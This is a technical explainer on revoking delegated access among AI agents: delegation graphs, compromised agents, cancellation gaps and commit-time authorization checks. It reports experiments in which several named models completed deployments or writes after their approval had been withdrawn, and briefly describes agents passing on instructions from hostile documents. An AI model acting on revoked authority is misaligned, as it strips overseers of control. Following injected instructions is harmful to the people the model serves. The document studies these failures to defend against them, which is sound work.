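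The draft leaves out much of what an issuer would need to carry out these requests. It doesn't explain how the issuer learns that Worker created Helper, which the issuer can't discover from its own records if Worker delegated offline. It defines an error for callers who lack permission to revoke an agent, but no rule for deciding who has permission. The security considerations section contains only "TBD".

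Repeated requests are another weak point. If Parent loses its connection before the reply arrives, it will probably try again. In the draft's example of a failed request, the error message is the same whether the agent never existed or somebody has already revoked its access, so Parent couldn't tell whether its earlier request had worked or it had misspelled Worker's identifier. RFC 7009 has a similar ambiguity, but a repeated request at least succeeds under it.

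### Pushing revocations to other services

Chen and Su's example reply reports that the issuer "emitted" 15 events, one for each revoked token. Ideally, the issuer would send such an event to every service that accepts the token, and each service would start rejecting the token within seconds. Services could then check tokens offline and still reject revoked ones before they expire. But the draft doesn't define the format of these events or how to deliver them, and a count of events sent doesn't show how many arrived.

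Lodderstedt and colleagues identified this gap in 2013, when they described the link between issuer and service as "currently non-standardized". Since then, RFC 8417 has defined a signed message for reporting a security event, and RFC 8935 has defined how one server pushes such messages to another. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has built on them with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, which includes an event for a revoked session. None of these standards describes a chain of agents, and they help Parent only if the issuer and the service both support them and have agreed to exchange events.

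The 2026 proposals for agents have not settled on a way to do this. Kumar's draft covers delegation through token exchange but leaves event delivery to other specifications. Schrock (2026), in *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts*, observes that new kinds of authorization for agents are appearing faster than ways to retract them. His draft defines a signed revocation statement that a service can verify offline. Parent could send this statement by any available route, including through a server it doesn't trust, but the statement would still have to reach the service.

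For now, Parent shouldn't assume that revoking a token at its issuer will stop other services from accepting it. Parent can test this by revoking a spare token and then using it to send each service a harmless request every few seconds. The time until the last service refuses the token is a better guide to the delay than the documentation, although a later revocation may take longer.

### When the network fails

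Suppose the deployment service loses its connection to the issuer at 12:00, and Parent revokes Worker's token at 12:01. At 12:02, the service receives one request from Worker and another from an agent that still has permission. Both tokens have valid signatures and neither has expired. The service cannot tell which one Parent revoked, so it must either refuse a valid request or accept a revoked token.

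UCAN's designers wanted people to be able to use and share access even when parts of a network can't communicate, so a service with an outdated revocation list may accept a revoked delegation. They contrast this with caretakers in the programming language E, which work over a live connection. If that connection breaks, the recipient loses access whether or not the grantor wanted to revoke it.

As with a caretaker, Worker can't use the token if it can't reach the gateway. With introspection, the service can rely on saved answers until they expire, and then has to choose whether to accept tokens it can't check. A short-lived token checked offline keeps working through a brief failure, but agents can't renew their tokens while the issuer is unreachable. If the failure lasts 15 minutes, all of them will have lost access, including those that Parent still trusts.

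A service with a revocation list needs a rule for how old the list may be. By default, Legant accepts tokens when its list is out of date and relies on their expiry to limit the damage. Developers can turn on a stricter setting that refuses tokens when the list is out of date. Warp 10 may accept a revoked token at startup, before it has loaded any list, but an optional setting reduces this risk.

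These defaults matter more if an attacker can cause the failure. If the service accepts tokens when its list is outdated, an attacker who controls Worker could prolong Worker's access by blocking the service's updates. If the service refuses them, the same attacker could stop every other agent's work. Parent has to decide which would do more harm.

When a service can't check whether a token is still valid, the right response will often differ between operations on the same system. Reading the repository could continue until the token expires, since a few more minutes of reading rarely justify stopping every agent. Deployment should stop until the service can confirm that the token is valid. This could block an urgent repair, so a person should have a separate way to deploy one.

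Parent may also lose its own connection and be unable to tell the issuer about the revocation. It should keep trying and record the access as still active until it receives confirmation. If the resource exists in only one place, as the deployment service does, UCAN lets Parent send the revocation directly to that service, which can confirm receipt.

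## Working out who loses access when one grant is withdrawn

Suppose Parent also starts an agent called Reviewer, which checks the code before release. Reviewer needs some tests fixed too, so it gives repository access to the same Helper that Worker uses. Helper starts an agent called Tester to run the tests and passes the access on. A delegation graph shows which agent received access from which, with one arrow, or edge, for each grant:

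```text
Parent ──> Worker ────> Helper ──> Tester
Parent ──> Reviewer ──> Helper
```

Parent is the root of this graph because no other agent in the graph gave it access. Worker now withdraws its grant to Helper. Chen and Su's proposed revocation request would name Helper and could cut off every agent below it, even though Reviewer still wants Helper to work.

### Answers from databases

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) addresses this problem in System R, an IBM database whose users could grant one another access to tables. It defines revocation so that the database ends up as if the grant had never been made. Under this rule, Helper keeps its access because Reviewer's grant doesn't depend on Worker's.

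Checking only whether Helper has another grant can leave Helper with access it should lose. Suppose Reviewer isn't involved, and Tester has granted access back to Helper. After Worker's withdrawal, Helper and Tester still have grants from each other, so each still seems entitled to access. Griffiths and Wade's database prevents this by recording the time of every grant. When Helper loses a grant, the database finds the earliest one Helper has left and cancels any grant that Helper made before it. Here it cancels Helper's grant to Tester. Tester then has no grant left, so the database also cancels Tester's grant to Helper, and both lose access.

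The same method can cut off Tester in the original example. Suppose Worker grants access to Helper, Helper grants it to Tester, and then Reviewer grants it to Helper. When Worker withdraws its grant, Helper keeps its access but Tester loses it, because Helper's grant to Tester came before Reviewer's grant to Helper. If Reviewer's grant had come first, Tester would have kept its access. Helper can't prevent this by repeating its grant to Tester before Worker withdraws, because System R keeps only the earlier of two identical grants. That departs from the definition, since the repeated grant would have been valid without Worker's.

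Griffiths and Wade acknowledge that a grantor such as Worker can't predict the outcome of a withdrawal, because it can't see what Helper has received from others. They propose letting Worker label its grant. If Helper uses the same label when it grants access to Tester, Worker's withdrawal ends Tester's access no matter what Reviewer has done. A caretaker has a similar effect without labels. Tester's requests go through either Worker's caretaker or Reviewer's, and they fail when that caretaker is off.

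Cutting off everyone downstream can also be excessive when the reason for the withdrawal is routine. In *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997) describe an employee who is promoted and no longer needs some of her old privileges. Under System R's rule, colleagues who depended on her grants would lose access, and someone would have to reissue those grants. Bertino and colleagues therefore add a revocation that stops at the recipient. If Worker were Helper's only source of access and withdrew its grant this way, Helper would lose access and Tester would keep it.

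Hagström and colleagues sorted such choices into a classification in 2001, which Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, explain and criticize. A revocation can be:

- **Local or global:** it affects only the recipient, or also those to whom the recipient granted access.
- **Weak or strong:** it leaves the recipient's grants from others alone, or also overrides those that depend on the revoker.
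- **A deletion or a denial:** somebody can grant the access again, or a recorded prohibition overrides new grants.

These choices give eight combinations, some of which have undesirable results. Suppose Parent has granted access directly to both Worker and Helper. Parent is about to carry out a strong, global deletion of Worker's access, and Worker is about to grant Helper the same access. If Parent acts first, Helper is unaffected, but if Worker acts first, Helper loses even the access that came directly from Parent. Cramer and Casini rewrite the definitions so that the order makes no difference, which matters for agents that run at the same time.

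### The rule of surviving paths

Liu and colleagues, who developed the VERA system, propose a rule that ignores the order of the grants. An agent has access if at least one unbroken path of grants leads to it from a root. When somebody withdraws a grant, the agents that lose access are those that a path reached before the withdrawal and no path reaches afterward:

```text
T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
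```

`G` is the delegation graph, `e` is the withdrawn grant, and `reach` gives every agent on a path from a root. The backslash means "except those in".

The result is exactly the set of agents whose every path used `e`. They lose access because removing `e` leaves them with no path, while any other agent keeps its access through a path that avoided `e`.

The calculation takes only a few lines of JavaScript:

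```js
function reach(roots, grants) {
  const found = new Set(roots);
  for (const agent of found) {      // also visits agents added below
    for (const grant of grants) {
      if (grant.from === agent) found.add(grant.to);
    }
  }
  return found;
}

function losesAccess(roots, grants, withdrawn) {
  const remaining = grants.filter((grant) => !withdrawn.has(grant));
  const after = reach(roots, remaining);
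  return [...reach(roots, grants)].filter((agent) => !after.has(agent));
}
```

When Worker withdraws its grant, the function returns an empty list, because Helper and Tester are still reachable through Reviewer. The function also handles mutual grants correctly, because two agents whose only grants come from each other are not reachable from a root.

Parent should run the calculation separately for each permission. If Worker had let Helper write to the repository and Reviewer had let it only read, a single graph for both permissions would still show a path through Reviewer after the one through Worker was removed, and Helper would wrongly keep write access.

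The older rules give different answers when Reviewer's grant to Helper came last:

| What Worker's withdrawal cuts | Helper | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent below the withdrawn grant | Loses access | Loses access |
| Every grant derived from Worker's, as with caretakers or labels | Keeps access | Loses access |
| Whatever depended on the grant when it was made, as in System R | Keeps access | Loses access |
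| Only Worker's grant to Helper, as Bertino and colleagues allow | Keeps access | Keeps access |
| Every agent with no surviving path | Keeps access | Keeps access |

For the row on derived grants, the table assumes that Helper passed on the access it got from Worker.

Under the surviving-path rule, Worker can withdraw a grant without anyone losing access. That suits Reviewer, but Worker may have wanted Helper to lose access. The reply to a revocation should therefore list who lost access and who kept it, so that Worker can ask Reviewer to withdraw its grant too.

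### Three ways to get it wrong

Cutting every agent below the withdrawn grant would stop Helper and Tester, although Reviewer still authorizes their work. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation. It interrupts legitimate agents but doesn't leave any agent with access it shouldn't have. If every agent has only one grantor, cutting the subtree removes access from the right agents. One proposal for agent credentials, the Agent Passport System, records a single parent for each agent, so it can't represent an agent like Helper that has more than one.

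Under-revocation is the opposite error, in which an agent keeps access it should have lost. Suppose Reviewer never granted anything, and Tester belongs to another company. Worker's withdrawal should stop both Helper and Tester, but if Worker's company searches only its own records, it will find Helper and miss Tester. Many existing controls have this limit. In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, deleting a role binding affects only one namespace, a named division of the system.

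Under-revocation can also happen when several grants are withdrawn at once and a program calculates the effect of each withdrawal correctly but separately. Suppose Worker and Reviewer both withdraw their grants to Helper during a security incident. If the program checks each withdrawal against the original graph, it finds both times that nobody loses access, because the other grant is still there. Helper and Tester therefore keep their access, although no path reaches either of them once both grants are gone.

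`losesAccess` avoids this by taking a set of withdrawn grants and removing them all before it looks for paths. Parent could also process the withdrawals one at a time, as long as it deletes each grant from the graph before processing the next one.

Liu and colleagues tested how often combining separate answers fails by generating 200 random graphs with 80 agents each and sampling groups of two to four grants to the same agent. Separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of the 39,991 groups. They missed an average of 0.24 agents per group and at most five. This failure rate should not be expected for arbitrary groups of withdrawals, because the grants in each sampled group all went to the same agent.

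### What the measurements show

Liu and colleagues also tested the rules on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting language-model agents. They used seven fixed workflows and 18 variants of a customer-support task, and ran each of these 25 cases 20 times. An adapter converted the calls between agents in the resulting 500 traces into 2,000 signed grants. In 13 of the 25 cases, at least one agent had more than one grantor. In eight, the sharing involved agents from different organizations.

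They then replayed the traces and withdrew one grant at a time. In 320 of these withdrawals, the affected agent had another grantor. The surviving-path rule always preserved its access, while cutting the subtree always removed it. Across all 1,960 withdrawals, cutting the subtree was correct in 36 percent and searching within one organization was correct in 49 percent. The single-organization search failed in all 880 cases where an agent in another organization should have lost access.

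These results show that the software applies the rule correctly, but they are weak evidence of how often the errors would occur in practice. The rule's perfect score was inevitable, because Liu and colleagues used the same rule to define the right answer. The 320 failures were also inevitable, because cutting the subtree always removes an agent that has another grantor. If the 20 runs of each workflow produced the same grants, the 320 withdrawals were only 16 different ones, each repeated 20 times.

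Liu and colleagues sensibly treat the 25 cases, rather than the 500 traces, as the units for estimating frequency. In the average case, cutting the subtree removed too many agents for 47 percent of the grants, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 29 to 65 percent. These figures describe only workflows they designed, most of them variants of one customer-support task.

The outside evidence is less direct. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications written by others, and 31 contained an agent with more than one incoming edge. But these edges show only which step may follow another, not whether one agent gave another access, so the number of agents that received access from more than one source could be much lower. Because 29 of the graphs contained loops, they could replay withdrawals on only the other 18.

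They also generated larger graphs, with up to 2,000 agents, in which cutting the subtree wrongly removed as many as 80 agents on average. The generator connected each new agent to two or four existing ones, so nearly every agent was shared by design. They did not observe a grantor actually revoking access in any of these tests, or find out whether the other grantor wanted the shared agent to continue. That would take logs from real deployments.

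### Checking the answer without the whole graph

A service that receives a revocation may not have the whole delegation graph, especially if several companies made the grants. VERA lets the service use signed evidence to check who loses access. The grantor's organization signs each grant, and the recipient's organization signs a complete list of the grants the recipient has accepted. A signed roster lists every agent that had access before the revocation.

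The service receives two lists, one of agents that lose access and one of agents that keep it. It then makes three checks:

1. Each agent that keeps access has a path of valid grants from a root.
2. No agent that loses access has a remaining grant from a root or from an agent that keeps access.
3. The two lists don't overlap, and together they match the roster.

The recipient's signed list prevents a dishonest sender from hiding Reviewer's grant to make Helper appear to have lost access. The roster prevents the sender from leaving an agent out of both lists. In the LangGraph replay, Liu and colleagues tested the checker with 760 requests that had unauthorized signatures or missing grants, and it rejected them all.

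For a generated graph of 2,000 agents, working out who lost access took about 2 milliseconds. Checking the evidence took 464 milliseconds, most of it spent verifying signatures. A service does this once for each revocation, not on every call. The evidence was about two-thirds the size of the full graph, so each company still learns a lot about the others' agents.

The checks are reliable only if the records are consistent, current and complete. An organization can sign contradictory lists, and a service can't act on a revocation it hasn't yet received. The graph also omits access that nobody records as a grant. If Helper pastes a bearer token into another agent's prompt, or carries out requests for that agent, the graph has no edge for VERA to remove.

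### When one surviving path is not enough

The surviving-path rule assumes that any one grant is sufficient, as Liu and colleagues state, but this assumption doesn't fit every policy. Suppose the deployment service lets Helper release an urgent fix only if both Worker and Reviewer approve. Both approve, and then Worker withdraws its approval. Helper should lose the right to deploy, but the path through Reviewer survives, so Helper keeps that right under the rule. Helper could also have deployed after only one approval.

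Zhu and Wang handle such policies by listing every minimal combination of roots that is sufficient to justify the access. The method works equally well for approvals. When somebody withdraws an approval, Parent crosses out every combination that includes it, and the access survives only if a combination remains:

| Approvals needed | Sufficient combinations | Left after Worker withdraws | Correct result | Surviving-path rule |
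|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker or Reviewer | {Worker}, {Reviewer} | {Reviewer} | Helper keeps access | Helper keeps access |
| Worker and Reviewer | {Worker, Reviewer} | None | Helper loses access | Helper keeps access |
| Any two of Worker, Reviewer and Parent | {Worker, Reviewer}, {Worker, Parent}, {Reviewer, Parent} | {Reviewer, Parent} | Helper keeps access | Helper keeps access |

The table assumes that everyone named has approved. For larger groups, counting the remaining approvals is easier than listing combinations, since a policy requiring any five of ten approvals has 252 combinations.

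Another option is to put the policy in the access check itself. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, build on OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system whose rules can combine relationships with "and", "or" and "but not". The policy for Helper might be:

```text
may deploy = approved by Worker
             AND approved by Reviewer
             BUT NOT suspended
```

The system evaluates the rule for each request, so Worker's withdrawal takes effect at the next check without anyone first working out which agents lose access. Parent may still need a list of those agents to notify them or stop their processes.

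A surviving grant may also have a different purpose from the one withdrawn. Worker might have asked Helper to change the login page, while Reviewer asked it only to repair the tests. If Helper then uses Reviewer's grant to keep working on the login page, it is continuing work that Worker has ended. Zhu and Wang call this root laundering when the grants come from different roots. They require the system to record which combination of roots each piece of work relies on. Before the work can continue under another combination, the system must make a new authorization decision for exactly the same operation. The new decision doesn't automatically cover subagents, and jobs Helper has already queued must be handled separately.

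### When an agent is compromised

Suppose Worker withdraws its grant because Helper has followed instructions in a hostile document. Helper's remaining access through Reviewer is then dangerous. Reviewer's grant shows that Reviewer once trusted Helper, but not that Helper is still safe to use. Tester may also be following hostile instructions that Helper passed on, even if Tester has a separate grant from Reviewer. Parent therefore has good reason to cut off Helper and every agent below it, and decide afterward which of them can have access again.

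Khan and Syed (2026) design an access-control model for such cases in *Agent-ZTA*. They distinguish the access an agent has received from the part it may use at a given moment. If Helper becomes compromised, a policy can restrict Tester even though Tester's credentials are still valid. The effects can also run in the other direction, because Worker may have read Helper's output. The system can then reassess the part of Worker's task that depends on that output. The system denies a request by default when required information about an agent's condition is missing or out of date.

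Khan and Syed limit these restrictions to the affected branch of the graph, so that one warning doesn't stop every agent. They support the design with worked examples, not experiments. The design also depends on another system to detect the compromise, and it is hard to say where a branch ends when branches share an agent. If the restriction covered only requests that Tester makes under Helper's grant, Tester could make the same requests under a grant from Reviewer, with the hostile text still in its context. When Parent suspects that an agent is compromised, it should therefore restrict that agent's requests under every grant.

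The delegation graph doesn't show every agent that might be affected, either. Helper could have sent the hostile text to an agent it never granted access to. To find that agent, Parent needs a record of messages as well as grants.

A temporary block makes a broad response easier to reverse. In Bertino and colleagues' model, a denial overrides a user's grants without deleting them, so the grants work again once somebody lifts the denial. Parent could block Helper and Tester at once, check what each has read, and unblock Tester if it appears unaffected.

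Parent can avoid much of this difficulty by not letting agents share subagents. If Worker and Reviewer each start their own copy of Helper, every agent has one grantor, and cutting the subtree removes exactly the agents that should lose access. The copies can't share what they learn about the code, and running both costs more. But a hostile document that one copy reads doesn't enter the other's context unless another agent passes it on.

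## Stopping work that was started before the revocation

Once Parent has worked out who should lose access, it can make their next requests fail. That doesn't stop what they have already started. Suppose Worker asks the deployment service to publish a new login page:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Worker submits the job. The service finds that Worker's grant is valid and puts the job in a queue. |
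| 12:00:20 | Parent revokes the grant. |
| 12:00:25 | Worker submits a second job, and the service refuses it. |
| 12:01:00 | The service takes the first job from the queue and publishes the page. |

The service checked the grant at 12:00:00, when it was valid, and acted on the result a minute later. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Murray's model checker found the same race in a membrane, where it can occur even if only a few instructions separate the check from the effect. The gap can be much longer with an agent, which may read an approval, spend an hour editing and testing code, and only then act on the approval.

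Many services guard against conflicting edits by having the writer state which version of a file it last read, then refusing the write if somebody has changed the file since. This check doesn't catch a revocation. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) points out that withdrawing an approval leaves the resource unchanged, so the version still matches and the service accepts the write.

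### What stays alive after a stop

Parent can cancel the task, end Worker's process or revoke its token. Each command closes one route to the deployment service but may leave others open. Zhu and Wang use "carrier" for anything that can preserve authority after the program that first used it has stopped, such as a queued message, a timer, a retry record, a reservation or a credential derived from another one.

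| What Parent does | What Parent then knows | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the deployment task | The service received the request | The publishing job, if it never checks for cancellation |
| Ends Worker's process | Worker's program has stopped on that machine | Helper, the job in the queue, a nightly job that Worker scheduled |
| Revokes Worker's token | The issuer has invalidated that token | The job in the queue, a deploy key that Worker made for Helper |

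Cancellation is usually a request that the other side may ignore. Model Context Protocol's draft specification makes cancellation optional. A client sends a notification that a request "should be terminated", and the result depends on the tool. The protocol's Ruby library "does not forcibly terminate tool code", according to its documentation, so a long-running tool has to check periodically for a cancellation signal and stop itself. A tool that never checks will run to the end, and the server will withhold its response. Parent gets no response whether the tool stopped or finished, so the lack of one isn't evidence that the deployment didn't happen.

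MCP's Tasks extension lets a client start a longer job and check on it later. *SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that defines the extension, gives each task a status. The status `cancelled` means that the request was cancelled before it completed, but doesn't show what the work had already set in motion. Chang and McCaffrey also advise clients to keep checking until the task reaches a final status or the client cancels it. A client that follows this advice may stop checking as soon as it requests cancellation, which is when Parent most needs to watch. Parent should keep checking after that request, and shouldn't assume that a missing task has stopped, because a server may delete a task's record after its time limit.

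The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for communication between agents, has a similar command. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for that command, a caller whose agent supports cancellation "should expect no more task updates". This guarantee covers only messages, so an agent that stopped sending updates but continued deploying would still meet it.

Ending Worker's process stops only what runs inside that process. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal on to its subagents, and that every agent have a limited lifespan. The limited lifespan is more dependable, since an orchestrator that crashes may not send the signal. But neither measure removes a job from the deployment service's queue.

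Revoking the token doesn't remove the job either. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six agent frameworks and found that none of the six reliably prevented later effects.

### Checking at the moment of the effect

The deployment service can close the gap by checking the grant again at the commit point, the last moment at which it can still refuse to publish. The check and the publication must happen as a single step. Otherwise the race remains, only in a narrower gap. Suppose the public servers run whichever version the service's database names, and the same database stores the grants:

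```js
function publish(job) {
  database.transaction(() => {
    const grant = database.getGrant(job.grantId);
    if (!grant.live || !grant.covers(job)) throw new Error("access revoked");
    database.setLiveVersion(job.target, job.commit);
  });
}
```

If the database runs each transaction as if no other were running at the same time, Parent's revocation, which is another write to this database, can't take effect between the check and the publication. If it comes before the transaction, the job fails. If it comes after, the page was already live when Parent revoked the grant.

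Git can do something similar. In one of Santos-Grueiro's test systems, the repository stores the grant as a Git reference, next to the references that name its branches. One Git operation then checks the grant, checks that the branch hasn't moved, and updates the branch.

Santos-Grueiro calls his rule commit-time authorization. It applies to the sink, meaning the component that makes an effect durable, which here is the deployment service. Before the sink applies an effect, it must find at least one complete and current justification for exactly that effect. A justification can have five parts. For the login page they might be:

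- **Grant:** Parent's approval of this deployment is still live.
- **Premise:** a fact behind the approval still holds, for instance that the main branch is at the commit Parent reviewed.
- **Dependency:** a step that had to come first, such as the tests, has finished.
- **Binding:** the request matches the approval in its target, operation and content.
- **Eligibility:** nobody has cancelled the run that this job belongs to.

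Every justification needs a grant and a binding, and the policy for each kind of effect determines which of the other three it also needs. Checking the binding catches errors that don't involve revocation. If Parent approves a deployment to a test server and Worker's request names the public server, the grant is live and nothing has changed, but the sink must still refuse the request.

### Why the parts must belong together

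Different services often supply the different parts. An approval service knows which grants are live, and a ticket service knows the current version of each ticket. Checking each part separately can authorize a change that nobody currently approves, as Santos-Grueiro shows with a request to change the status of a ticket. Two people, or one person twice, have approved the change:

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
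|---|---|---|
| Version of the ticket when given | 7 | 8 |
| Is the approval still live? | Yes | No, its owner revoked it |
| Is the ticket still at that version? | No, it is now at version 8 | Yes |

A program that checks each requirement separately looks for a live approval and finds approval 3. It then looks for a current statement of the ticket's version and finds the one that came with approval 4. Both are genuine and up to date, so the program makes the change. But approval 3 was for an earlier version of the ticket, which may have lacked a warning that somebody has since added. The only approval of version 8, the current version, is the one its owner revoked.

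The correct rule and the faulty one differ in the order of two phrases:

```text
correct:  some justification exists in which every part is valid
faulty:   for every part, some justification exists in which that part is valid
```

To apply the correct rule, each service signs its statement together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and the sink rejects any set of statements with different identifiers. Approval 3 then fails because its version is out of date, approval 4 fails because it is no longer live, and the mixture fails because its identifiers don't match. If approval 4 were still live, the change would go ahead on that approval alone, because an invalid justification doesn't invalidate a valid one. In the same way, an agent can keep its access through a surviving path.

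Santos-Grueiro proved, using the proof assistant Lean to check each step, that under this rule every accepted change has a live grant given at the ticket's current version. The proof assumes that services make honest statements, never reuse an identifier, and require a premise for this kind of change. If a service did reuse an identifier, the mixture could pass. Santos-Grueiro found this kind of mixing only in cases he constructed, so it is worth designing against, but nobody has yet documented it in a product.

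### When approvals and effects live in different services

A single transaction can't cover two companies' databases. If Parent's approvals are in one service and the deployments in another, the deployment service can check whether an approval is still valid, but the approval may be revoked after the check and before the service publishes.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation. The approval service checks the justification and issues a signed permit for one exact effect, which works once and expires at a fixed time. The deployment service uses up the permit in the same step as the publication. If Parent revokes the approval before the approval service issues the reservation, there is nothing to use. If Parent revokes it afterward, the reservation keeps working until it expires:

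```text
longest time from issue to use = lifetime + 2 × largest clock error
```

With a lifetime of one second and clocks within a millisecond of the true time, that is 1.002 seconds. A reservation is therefore also a carrier, though a small one, because it covers a single effect. Stopping it sooner would require either reservations that Parent can revoke or a commit that both services coordinate.

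The parent will want a reservation to have a short lifetime, but it has to last long enough for the client to use it. When Santos-Grueiro ran sixteen workers inside one client program, almost none could use a reservation that lasted 100 milliseconds, because the client took a median of 342 milliseconds to pass it on. When each worker had its own process, about 96 percent succeeded within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300. A longer lifetime doesn't help workers that compete to change the same object, because the first write creates a new version and the other fifteen reservations are for the old one.

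### Evidence from products and models

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed since the approval. In one of these, a user approved a Claude Code plugin at a fixed commit, but the product could run the latest commit of a branch with the same name. In the other five advisories, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw could run an approved script after somebody had rewritten it.

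Only one of the 17 advisories closely resembles a revocation. In that case, OpenClaw could carry out a queued action after the policy that had allowed it became stricter. The advisories are so better evidence that actions fail to match their approvals than that revocations arrive too late. Thirteen of them concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't use them to estimate how common such failures are.

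He also tested how models behave when their authority changes partway through a task. An agent worked on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. Its instructions permitted the change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. Once the agent had received the result of its first preparation step or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. In some runs the agent received no signal. In others it received a notice along with that result, or had a tool for checking the status at any time. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36 unless it states otherwise, in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorized effect on a service that didn't check:

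| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The figures for Fable leave out runs in which its provider refused a request under its policy on cybersecurity.

The "no signal" column overstates how careless the models were. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent could not have discovered the change, so any completion counted as unauthorized. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered it by rereading the record. Sonnet still completed nine of those 14 runs without authority, and Gemma completed 13.

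A notice almost eliminated the problem for GPT, Fable and Sonnet. It helped Qwen less, mainly because Qwen often sent the final write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. Parent should therefore tell Worker about a revocation rather than rely on Worker to ask.

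A notice still can't replace a check at the sink, because Parent may revoke access after the agent has read its last message. Some models also fail to act on what they read. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro gave each model records, some explicitly marked as no longer valid, and asked it to commit or abort each one. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 invalid records. GPT committed four, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones.

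### Twelve releases without approval

Another experiment closely resembles Parent's situation. Santos-Grueiro had models fix two old bugs in the Python library Requests, run the tests, commit the code and publish it, using OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents. A release service outside the agent's sandbox held separate grants for production and for staging, a trial area. In some runs, the service revoked the production grant just after the agent had read it, without telling the agent.

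GPT, Fable and Sonnet each attempted both tasks twice under each condition, for 12 runs per condition. When the release service checked only that the branch hadn't moved, it applied all 12 production releases whose grants had been revoked. When it also checked the grant at the commit point, it applied none of them, but still applied all 12 releases in the runs without a revocation. After being refused, the agents published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. The instructions named staging as the fallback, and the staging grant was still active.

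A service that doesn't check grants will accept a revoked one, so the 12 unauthorized releases demonstrate the problem but don't measure a failure rate. They also show why nobody might notice such a release, since the code in all 12 passed its tests. In three retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the official scorer also gave full marks to all 12 runs in which Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made a change after losing permission, because it compares only the final contents of the database. If Parent evaluates its agents only by results, an unauthorized deployment will look like a success.

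The check adds negligible delay compared with the time a model takes to write a request. Santos-Grueiro's program CommitGate selects a justification before the sink makes its own final check. Compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy and used the same reservations, CommitGate added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the first check of each request. It added less than a millisecond on average to the complete path, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. A service that currently makes no such check would also have to wait for a reservation, which took about 26 to 30 milliseconds in one desktop run. CommitGate is optional, since a sink that performs every check on its own is just as safe.

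A larger drawback is that the policy refuses harmless work. In tests with the agent framework LangChain, it tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field that the model had never read led to three or four refusals for each model. The models also invalidated their own approvals: all five sent two approved writes in one message, and the service refused the second because the first had changed the ticket's version. Parent can reduce such refusals by tying an approval only to the facts it depends on. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, doing so preserved all nine harmless changes that a single counter for the whole service had blocked.

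### Proving that nothing is left

A check at the commit point refuses a late job when it arrives, but Parent can't tell from this whether more jobs are coming. Parent may need to know that before it declares an incident over or lets another team use the deployment service. The check also protects only the sinks that perform it.

Zhu and Wang's protocol is a way to establish that a withdrawn grant can cause no further effects. They call this condition root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original source of authority, here Parent's grant, and other work can continue under other grants. Each grant has a numbered epoch, or period of validity. To end epoch 4, the protocol goes through these steps:

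1. Parent records that epoch 4 is over. From then on, nobody can issue, widen or pass on access under it. The same record fixes a list of the services, agents and message channels through which work under epoch 4 could reach an effect, and of the messages already sent.
2. Each sink installs a barrier, which refuses any effect that relies on epoch 4.
3. Each service and each machine that runs agents reports its remaining carriers. Every carrier must have ended, lost its ability to cause effects, committed its effect before the barrier, or moved to another grant that is sufficient on its own.
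4. A verifier matches every message sent under epoch 4 with exactly one outcome: the recipient accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired.
5. The verifier answers yes, no or cannot tell.

The first step doesn't stop work that is already under way, because the sinks need time to learn of it. Suppose the deployment service installs its barrier three seconds later:

| Time | What happens | Result |
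|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Parent retires epoch 4 | Nobody can issue new access under it |
| 12:00:02 | The service commits Worker's login page | The page goes live |
| 12:00:03 | The service installs its barrier | |
| 12:00:05 | A job from Helper reaches the commit point | The service refuses it |

After installing the barrier, the service signs a receipt for the login page deployment. The receipt identifies the exact effect and shows that it came before the barrier. Parent can't prevent that deployment, but it learns from the receipt that the deployment happened. The service takes the order of the two events from its own log, so its clock and Parent's don't have to agree.

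Whether the barrier stops queued jobs depends on where the service puts its commit point. If the service checks grants only when a job enters the queue, entering the queue is the commit point. Every job already in the queue at 12:00:03 would receive a receipt and go ahead, perhaps hours later. If the service checks again when it publishes, the barrier stops those jobs too.

Matching messages deals with a less obvious gap. Suppose the deployment service reports that its queue is empty. A moment later, Worker's machine sends it a job and then reports that it has nothing left to send. Both reports are true, but the job is still in transit. Counting messages isn't enough either, since a lost message and a duplicate would cancel out. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message its own identifier and require one recorded outcome for each.

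The verifier returns "no" if any carrier is known to be still active, even if other evidence is missing. It returns "cannot tell" if no carrier is known to be active but a report is missing, or if two reports conflict. It returns "yes" only if the evidence is complete. Waiting, retrying or an agent's own statement that it has stopped cannot change a "no" or "cannot tell" to "yes". Parent may have to wait indefinitely for an offline service, because the service's silence is not treated as success.

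### What the tests of the protocol can show

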